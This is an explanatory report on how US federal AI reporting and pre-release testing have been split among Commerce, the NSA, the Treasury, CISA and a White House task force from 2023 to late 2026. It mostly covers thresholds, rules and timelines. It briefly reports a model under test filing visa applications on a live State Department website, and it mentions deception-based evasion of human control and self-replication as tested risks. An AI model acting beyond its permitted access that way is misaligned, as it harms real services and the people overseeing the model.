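# Who Enforces Federal AI Reporting Requirements: The Division of Authority among Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Intelligence Agencies

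## What is an AI reporting order, and what does it mean to enforce one?

An AI reporting order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies to collect specified information from the companies that build the most capable AI models (usually called frontier developers) or from the owners of the very large computing clusters that such models need. The only compulsory one so far is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Its text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers planned training runs, the ownership and protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

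No federal agency now enforces a reporting duty that applies to developers because they build frontier models, as opposed to duties they may have as public companies or government contractors. Each scheme since 2023 has had a different lead. The Commerce Department ran the 2023 scheme. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the voluntary testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House's demands for incident reports in autumn 2026 came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence (DNI).

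That was still the position in early December 2026, and the latest reported federal move was towards less compulsion. On November 12, task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more freely, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Advocacy groups were still asking for duties that do not exist. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, the tech coalition Chamber of Progress called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

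What counts as an AI reporting order, and what it means to enforce one, may soon change. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, and has 120 days, until around February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### From statute to demand

An executive order binds the agencies it addresses, but a private company has to obey it only if a law authorizes its requirements. An order usually takes five steps to become binding on a company, and the 2023 order illustrates most of them.

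1. Congress passes a statute that contains a power to demand information. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense. Its section 705 lets the government require information from companies.
2. The president delegates that power. Congress gave it to the president, who does not send out questionnaires, so it has to pass to a department head. The 2023 order has a clear example involving another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It authorizes the Secretary of Commerce "to employ all powers granted to the President" by that Act, for the purpose of rules about foreign customers of US cloud companies.
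3. An executive order tells the official what to do with the power. Biden's said that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports. The addressee of that sentence is the Secretary, and no developer breaks the law merely by ignoring it.
4. The agency writes a rule, normally after publishing a draft for comment, that fixes who must report, what they must report and when. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed one in September 2024 and never finished it.
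5. The agency sends a demand to a named company, with a deadline.

Not every case needs all five. Section 705 allows demands by regulation, subpoena or other means, and BIS has standing regulations for industrial surveys, so it can question a company without waiting for a rule about AI. It routinely surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America listed, under its Defense Production Act heading, a survey by BIS and the Defense Department of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The 2023 order also set interim thresholds so that reporting could begin before Commerce set its own. The main one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

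The steps do depend on each other, though. When Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, he removed the third step and, with it, the instruction behind the draft rule. The statute remained, and a later president could sign a new order under it. Losing the statute would be worse for the government, because without one no order can compel anyone. That is a risk with the DPA, which Congress has to keep renewing. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the expiry date as September 30, 2026, and did not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from expiry.

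The June 2026 order, number 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers can give the government early access to their models. This framework covers only step three. The order names no statute that would compel a developer to take part, and it calls for no rule or demand. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. That list omits reporting, so the clause probably would not block a separate reporting rule under another law, but it does not create one either. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out, and thinks this leaves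 agencies room to build incentives for joining.

Public warnings are harder to classify because they can sound like legal orders. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. The Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Its leaders listed "delayed notification" among the things that "will not be tolerated". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to the White House account that Stan relays, and Eastland describes the threatened consequences as "unspecified". Without a statute or rule behind it, the task force's statement amounts to a strong request.

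It is a strong request from people a company would rather not antagonize, and other agencies have their own powers. Days after the industry's leaders signed a nonbinding accord with Trump in September, the Federal Trade Commission raised the threat of legal action over product safety. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described an administration that had embraced legal liability as its way of enforcing AI safety. This kind of liability is poorly suited to getting reports because it attaches to harm. A company may have to pay for damage it causes, but it breaks no federal reporting rule by keeping quiet about a near miss. Liability can even discourage candor, since a frank report gives a plaintiff evidence of what the company knew and when. In November, task force officials gave this chilling effect as their reason for changing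 course.

### Four jobs that "enforce" runs together

Enforcing a reporting requirement can mean at least four things: setting the rule, collecting the reports, prosecuting a failure to report, or judging the dispute. One office seldom does all four.

The income tax return is the reporting duty most people know. Congress requires people to file, and the Treasury fills in the details with regulations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a bureau of the Treasury, collects the returns and can charge late filers a penalty on its own. It cannot imprison anyone, so it refers willful failures to file to the Justice Department, whose lawyers decide whether to prosecute. Federal district courts try the criminal cases, and the Tax Court hears many of the disputes about money owed. The IRS would get much less cooperation without these prosecutors and courts, though most people would say that "the IRS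 enforces it", which is fair shorthand.

Here is the same division for AI, under the 2023 order and for the incident reports of late 2026.

| Job | Income tax return | 2023 AI order | AI incident reports, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Congress and the Treasury | Commerce, after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the DNI | No binding rule; NIST, NSA and CISA publish voluntary practices |
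| Collecting the reports | IRS | Commerce | NIST, NSA and CISA offer channels; the task force is designing its own process |
| Prosecuting a failure | Justice Department | Justice Department | No federal offense of failing to report |
| Judging the dispute | Tax Court and other federal courts | Federal courts | No duty for a court to apply |

The last column is unusual because by late 2026 several government offices were willing to receive a report, but none had a rule requiring developers to send one. News stories that name the agency "in charge" of AI reporting usually refer to the second row. Even the 2023 order was imprecise on this point. It directed developers to give their information to "the Federal Government", while its separate provision on cloud companies named the Secretary of Commerce as the recipient.

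The June 2026 order gives the Attorney General a role, but that role concerns people who use AI to break into computers. It does not cover a developer that declines to share a model with the government, so it does not fill the missing third row.

### The agencies and their changing names

- BIS, in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and industrial surveys, and drafted the unfinished AI reporting rule.
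- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in Commerce, writes standards, and its AI testing center, CAISSI, works through voluntary agreements with developers.
- The State Department conducts foreign policy, and Commerce had to consult it on the 2023 thresholds.
- The Defense Department houses the NSA, whose director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June 2026 order.
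- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, and the 2023 order told it to build tools that test AI for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, among others.
- The DNI oversees the intelligence agencies, and the current one, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force.
- CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks, and its binding directives reach federal agencies and not companies.
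- The Treasury shares the lead on the June 2026 framework and has the task of forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents most agencies in court.

Several of these names have changed, which makes the documents confusing to compare. The testing center has had three names. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, it began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST (2026) slides from March 27 still use the second name. The center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses the third name, although one of its news items still uses "CAISI".

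The latest change is part of a wider change in terminology. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (the White House, 2026), an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found on December 6 that some agencies were still writing "AI". The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second title since a September 2025 order. The June 2026 order uses that title throughout, while the CAISSI page lists the "Department of Defense" among its partners.

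New names do not move legal powers from one office to another. The term "super intelligence" could matter more, because the scope of a reporting duty depends on definitions. The 2023 order took its definition of AI from a statute, and an executive order cannot rewrite a statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. A future rule that used that definition would still have to comply with the statute authorizing the rule.

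### The schemes in order

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which tells Commerce to require reports under the DPA.
- September 2024: BIS proposes a rule to put the reporting on a regular footing.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the order, with the rule still unfinished.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary pre-release testing under the Treasury, NSA and CISA.
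- September 29, 2026: The White House unveils the renaming order and the industry accord. The vice president praises working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
- Early October 2026: Trump announces the task force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its demand for immediate disclosure follows within days.
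- October 16, 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA publish voluntary practices for handling incidents while AI agents are in training or evaluation. NIST credits its part to CAISSI.
- November 12, 2026: Task force officials advise agencies to ease liability for companies that report.

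## Who was in charge under the 2023 reporting order?

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 put the Commerce Department in charge, and within Commerce the work fell to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The only formal role of State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence was to advise on how large a model or computing cluster had to be before anyone had to report it.

### What section 4.2 covered

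Subsection (a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from model developers and cluster owners.

The developers were companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition even if safeguards blocked access to them, for example by making it refuse questions about nerve agents.

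Developers had to report on:

- Training: any current or planned training, and how the company protects the process, physically and electronically, against sophisticated attackers.
- Weights: who owns and holds them, and how the company guards them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so this is mostly a question about theft.
- Tests: how the model did in red-team testing, and what the company did about the results.

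NIST was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results on four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to get, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The wording covered testing that a company "has conducted" but did not require any tests, so a developer that had never checked for self-replication apparently had nothing to report on it.

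The duty to report clusters applied to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster, even if they never trained a model on it. If a developer rented its computing, the developer would report the training and the owner of the machines would report the cluster.

Subsection (b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis," "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. These four officials had a right to be heard, but Commerce made the decision. The consultation requirement covered only the technical conditions. Nothing in the reporting provisions gave the four a say over Commerce's questions, a right to copies of the answers, or a role in taking action against a company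 that did not respond.

### The thresholds in figures

The order had three interim thresholds:

- for most models, more than 10^26 computing operations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for clusters, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

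The model figures are totals, while the cluster figure is a speed, so dividing one by the other gives a training time:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At full speed, the smallest reportable cluster could therefore train a model at the main threshold in under two weeks. Real clusters run slower because their chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the same job takes about 29 days. A biological model at its own threshold needs only 1,000 seconds at full speed, or roughly 17 minutes, which suggests that the drafters were much more worried about biology.

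Each duty also covered cases that the other missed. Someone with a cluster a tenth of the reportable size would not have had to report the cluster, but could still have reached 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed, and would then have had to report the model.

The threshold of 10^20 operations per second was high for 2023. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to qualify. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would halve the count to 50,000. The order did not specify a number format, so an owner with 70,000 chips could have argued either that the cluster qualified or that it did not.

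### The demands of January 2024

Without waiting for a rule, BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. This was the only time companies received an actual demand to report under the order.

The White House monitored progress on the order. Its AI Council was due to review that progress on January 29, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. However, Section 4.2 only entitled the government to information. It gave the government no power to block the release of a model with poor test results.

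BIS would also have struggled to compare those results. Boak reported that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard within them, because NIST had not yet developed one. Two developers could both report that they had tested whether their models could help with cyberattacks, yet have run quite different tests.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

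The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but a survey covers only one point in time. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would make the reporting quarterly (Federal Register 2024, volume 89, page 73612) by adding a section to its existing regulations on industrial surveys. BIS traced its authority to the DPA through Executive Order 13603, which had delegated the survey power to Commerce years earlier, and a further delegation from Commerce to BIS.

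The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centers. The rule did not cover a foreign laboratory that trained its models abroad with no American entity involved, however large the models were.

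BIS also adjusted the thresholds.

| | Order, October 2023 | BIS draft, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
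| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | One data center | No such limit |

"Without sparsity" means that BIS wanted a chip's ordinary speed, not the higher speed that manufacturers often advertise for chips that can skip zeros in a calculation. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. This is the industry's convention, and counting them as one operation would halve the figure.

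The new cluster definition tripled the minimum network speed, which excluded slower clusters. It also dropped the single-site condition, so it covered machines spread over several buildings or states as long as fast links joined them. Developers were starting to train across sites, and under the old wording they could easily have avoided reporting by doing so.

The change from "model" to "training run" may matter. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to teach a model to predict text, and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. The total, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, puts the model over the order's threshold. Under the draft, the developer is over the threshold only if the two stages count as one run. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data" and included both stages, but did not specify whether a developer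 had to add them together.

BIS went beyond the order in what it would ask developers to report. Its questions would cover training, weights and tests, plus "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS presented this last category as part of what section 4.2 mandates, although the order lists only the first three. BIS also said the questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so in practice it could have asked developers about almost anything related to their most capable models.

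The order had been vague about who would receive the reports. The draft settled this by having developers email BIS, and it named no other recipient.

### One developer's reporting cycle

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and a fictional company, Larkspur, is planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations for August to November of that year.

1. April 15, 2025. This is the first quarterly date. (The others are July 15, October 15 and January 15.) Larkspur has to notify BIS of any qualifying activity planned in the next six months, which means up to October 15. The August run falls inside that window, so Larkspur sends an email.
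2. April 22. BIS replies with its detailed questions. Larkspur has 30 calendar days, until May 22, to describe its training plans, the security around its weights and its test results so far.
3. June 2. BIS decides that the response is incomplete, because Larkspur has left out who can physically enter the building where it stores the weights. Larkspur has 14 days to resubmit. If the new version is also incomplete, another 14 days begin.
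4. June 23. BIS wants one of the answers clarified. Larkspur has seven days for this, and may ask for more time.
5. July 15 and October 15. Larkspur notifies BIS again, first about the coming run and then about the run in progress. More questions can follow each time.
6. January 15, 2026. The run ended in November, within the quarter that this notification covers, so Larkspur reports it once more. It plans nothing else of that size.
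7. April 2026 to October 2027. For seven quarters in a row Larkspur confirms by email that it has nothing to report. After that it can stop until it plans another large run.

Larkspur never has to wait for permission. It could start training in August with half of BIS's questions unanswered, and the training run would be lawful even though the paperwork would be late.

The quarterly schedule also couldn't guarantee that BIS would learn of a model before it was trained. Suppose Larkspur decides on April 16 to train a model as soon as possible. Its next notification is due on July 15, 90 days later, and its answers to BIS's questions are due 30 days after the questions arrive. A cluster at the reporting threshold can perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about a month at a realistic speed. Larkspur could therefore train the model, and perhaps release it, before BIS knew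 it existed. The schedule did provide advance notice from companies that plan far ahead, as the largest developers usually do.

### BIS's reasons, and the weak points it asked about

BIS had to justify these reporting requirements under a statute about industrial supply for national defense, so the reasons it gave in the Federal Register are about defense manufacturing. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to improve how their equipment maneuvers, and makers of radar and satellites use it to clean up signals. BIS argued that to keep American suppliers competitive, the government needs to know how many US companies are building the most capable models and whether it should encourage more of them. BIS also argued that the government needs test results because an unreliable model in a weapon can kill people, and security information because an enemy might disable or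 manipulate a model that the military depends on. Finally, it said the government needs to know about dangerous capabilities because adversaries and non-state groups might use the same models, in which case the defense industry would have to prepare.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Asking how a company protects a model that the armed forces may come to rely on is close to what industrial surveys have always done. Asking whether a chatbot can copy itself to another server is less similar, and BIS connected it to the defense industry only by saying that the government might need to invest in countermeasures. The public case for the order, as Buchanan put it, was about whether AI was safe for everyone, and BIS restated that case in the terms of the statute it had.

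The agency took public comments until October 11, 2024, and asked particularly for advice on the quarterly schedule, data storage and the thresholds.

The estimated burden was small. BIS put it at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. With five, it is 1,000 hours each. A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can afford either. The estimate is shaky, though, because BIS had not settled its questions and could keep adding to them, and a full account of every red-team test would take longer to write than ten pages on building security.

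Storage was arguably the bigger worry for companies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive". A collection of documents describing how each leading American developer guards its weights would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and the companies would have had to trust BIS's security as well as their own. BIS promised to treat everything as confidential under the DPA, which prohibits disclosure unless the president finds that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defense. This restricts publication but does not protect the information from a break-in.

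BIS acknowledged that the threshold of 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use", which explains the estimate of zero to 15 companies. The rule targeted the next generation of models, and BIS expected more companies to cross the threshold as the technology advanced. It added that the Secretary would update the thresholds over time, which "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". BIS thus expected that any problem would come from covering too many companies, and that the solution would be to raise the thresholds.

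### The revocation and what it left behind

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's orders. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

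BIS had not issued a final rule in the little over three months since the comment period ended. A proposed rule is not binding, so companies had no obligations under it. No quarterly notification ever came due, and the January 2024 survey seems to have been the only mandatory reporting the scheme produced.

In principle, BIS could still have finished the rule, since its survey power did not depend on the Biden order. But the draft took its topics, definitions and thresholds from that order, and the new administration had just told agencies to find and remove what remained of it, so a bureau inside the Commerce Department was not going to finish the rule on its own initiative.

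There seems to be no public account of how many companies answered the survey, what they disclosed, or whether anyone outside BIS read their answers. The draft referred to companies that "have already submitted complete information", which suggests that BIS had at least some usable responses by September 2024. The revocation did not by itself release or destroy these responses, and their confidentiality came from the DPA and BIS's survey regulations rather than the order. The government may therefore still hold a description of the leading American AI projects as they stood in early 2024, though it would now be mostly of historical interest.

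### Would the threshold work in 2026?

If a president reissued section 4.2 today with the same numbers, it would miss many of the models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many used "considerably less", in Anthropic's words as quoted by the pseudonymous forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). backslashN adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning stage, so the models are under the threshold even on this stricter count.

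Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects them to improve faster as AI does more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. The threshold remained in use after the federal order ended because state legislation adopted it. Anthropic had called the threshold a starting point when it supported California's law.

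Other developers still train models above the reporting threshold. In a December 2, 2026 note on figures from the research group Epoch AI, Our World in Data puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model. The cluster described in the 2023 order would need about 109 days at full speed to do that much work. The seven largest models on the list all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Some of these figures are outside estimates, and about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest. The estimates call for some caution because Anthropic's disclosure revealed that outsiders had been overestimating the computing behind Claude.

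Replying to backslashN, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" in Anthropic's statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that some of the mid-sized Opus models fell below that number. If that is right, the old threshold would still have covered the most capable models from each of the big developers but missed the tier beneath them.

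That gap would be smaller than it sounds, at least for large companies. Under the BIS draft, a single run above the threshold obliged a developer to notify BIS, which could then ask about its work on "dual-use foundation models". BIS defined that term by capability and number of parameters, with no minimum amount of computing, so one very large model might have led to questions about all the developer's smaller ones. However, BIS's introduction to the draft described the requirements as intended for models that meet the technical conditions, and a company's lawyers would surely have cited that sentence to resist such questions. A developer that kept every model below 10^26 would never have to notify BIS, and so would not face these questions at all.

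Anthropic's own remedy is to lower the threshold tenfold. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers. A cluster of the size specified in the 2023 order could reach that level in about 28 hours at full speed. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and he considers that result reasonable. In 2024, BIS was considering raising the threshold.

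A lower computing-power threshold would help for a while, but better algorithms will make it outdated too, so McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A more durable measure is hard to find. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Trump's June 2026 order relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities instead of computing power or loss.

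## Who runs the pre-release testing set up in 2026?

Under the order President Trump issued in June 2026, the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) share the lead on pre-release testing, and the Director of the NSA decides which models it covers. It is harder to tell who runs the testing day to day, because the White House has kept the resulting framework private and because that summer's most forceful intervention came from the Commerce Department, which has only a consulting role under the order.

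### Who does what under section 3

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to produce two things. One was a classified benchmarking process, to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and fix the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. The text in the Federal Register divides the work like this:

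| Job | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmarking process and the framework | Treasury; Defense through the NSA; Homeland Security through CISA | White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA Director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA Director; other Defense officials "as appropriate" |
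| Choose the trusted partners who get a model early | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |

The Treasury and NIST help to build the test, but neither appears in the second row because the NSA Director does not have to ask them before deciding that a model is covered.

The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. It refers to determining a "threshold" and then has the NSA Director make "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, and Defense One, in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, both interpret it as the power to designate individual models. The NSA holds the power under either interpretation.

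Defense One compared the signed order with a draft from May and found that the words "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" had been added to Commerce's part. The addition directs Commerce's contribution through its standards agency rather than BIS, the bureau that controls exports and ran the 2023 reporting scheme.

Section 3 does not name the State Department, the Energy Department or the Director of National Intelligence, all of whom Commerce had to consult in 2023. The three lead departments can include them when coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate", but they don't have to. Energy's absence fits the test's narrow focus on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order.

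### Why the lead moved away from Commerce

The administration does not seem to have explained the move, so the available reasons are other people's inferences.

The Commerce Department's testing center, called CAISI at the time of the order, had been evaluating models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the program and that the center would be the industry's main government contact for AI testing. It also said the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Four weeks later, the order gave the decisive job to the NSA. Tillipman calls this "a choice, not a gap" and presumes it was deliberate, because hacking is the NSA's specialty and the information about who might attack whom is classified.

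Secrecy is a plausible reason, but it can't be the whole one, because the May agreements already had the Commerce center testing models in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The NSA adds its own knowledge of attacks and attackers. Tillipman accepts that the NSA should contribute this knowledge in a confidential annex, but would have left the standard itself with CAISI, because understanding a threat well doesn't necessarily make an agency the right one to run a standard that companies' sales may depend on.

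An essay in Lawfare on the May draft found it unclear why the Treasury, rather than CISA or NIST, should run the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It suggested that the reason might be Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "outsized" influence on AI policy since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking hacking abilities. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive took security concerns about Anthropic's models to Bessent in June, which gives this explanation some support. If the Treasury has the role because of Bessent, the arrangement might not last after he leaves.

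### What a developer does

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from the 2023 example, has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Larkspur wants to give a few banks and software companies access on October 1, and everyone else on November 1.

Larkspur begins by asking the government whether the model is covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so Larkspur may get an answer without learning where the threshold is or how far the model exceeded it. It cannot force them to disclose more, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The model could still be designated if Larkspur never asked, since, as Tillipman points out, the order does not require the NSA Director to wait for a developer's request.

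If the model is covered, Larkspur can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from the date the partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. For Larkspur, the window opens on September 1, 61 days before the public gets the model. Because 30 days is a maximum, two days of access would also satisfy the order.

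During this time Larkspur and the government pick the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The order does not specify what happens if Larkspur and the officials disagree about a partner.

Larkspur can release its model on October 1 whatever the testers have found. Section 3 contains no procedure for extending the window, attaching conditions or objecting to a release. It ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for building or releasing a model.

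The disclaimer and the 30-day access period both reflect objections from technology leaders. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but canceled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Tillipman, their main public objection was the race with China, but their narrower worry that a voluntary review might become a licensing requirement is more legally revealing. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer.

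### A finished framework that nobody has published

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had sent edits to a draft in late July, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. On August 4 the Office of the National Cyber Director presented the framework to more than ten companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, and says it was unclear whether the document was final because people at the meeting were discussing a further event.

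The White House has chosen to keep the framework's text private. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official who spoke to Axios accepted this distinction but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The text was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on October 13 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It seems not to have been released since.

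What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the briefings. By their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework:

- defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two
- excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release
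- requires high-security storage during the review, limits on which employees can use the model, and detailed logs of who did
- gives the review to various officials instead of a single office.

The apparent exclusion of open models is the most surprising of these. The order judges models by how well they can hack, and an open model that passes the threshold is arguably the harder case, since its developer cannot withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. Officials told the companies that they would not start voluntary testing of open models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

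Secrecy also makes it hard to recruit companies to a voluntary scheme. People in the industry told Semafor they worried that companies not invited to the briefing may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later proposed its own disclosure rules, objected on behalf of people outside the industry. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

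### Who has joined, and which models the government has seen

There is no public list of participants in the August framework, and it is unclear whether joining involves a signature. OpenAI said within days of the June order that it would comply and give the government early access to its covered models. Anthropic praised the order as an important step.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This document is separate from the pre-release testing arrangement. It has the companies set up internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Rugaber,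 Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The steps these articles describe involve companies checking themselves and do not include giving a model to the NSA.

The models that the government is known to have examined, or at least received, all predate the finished framework:

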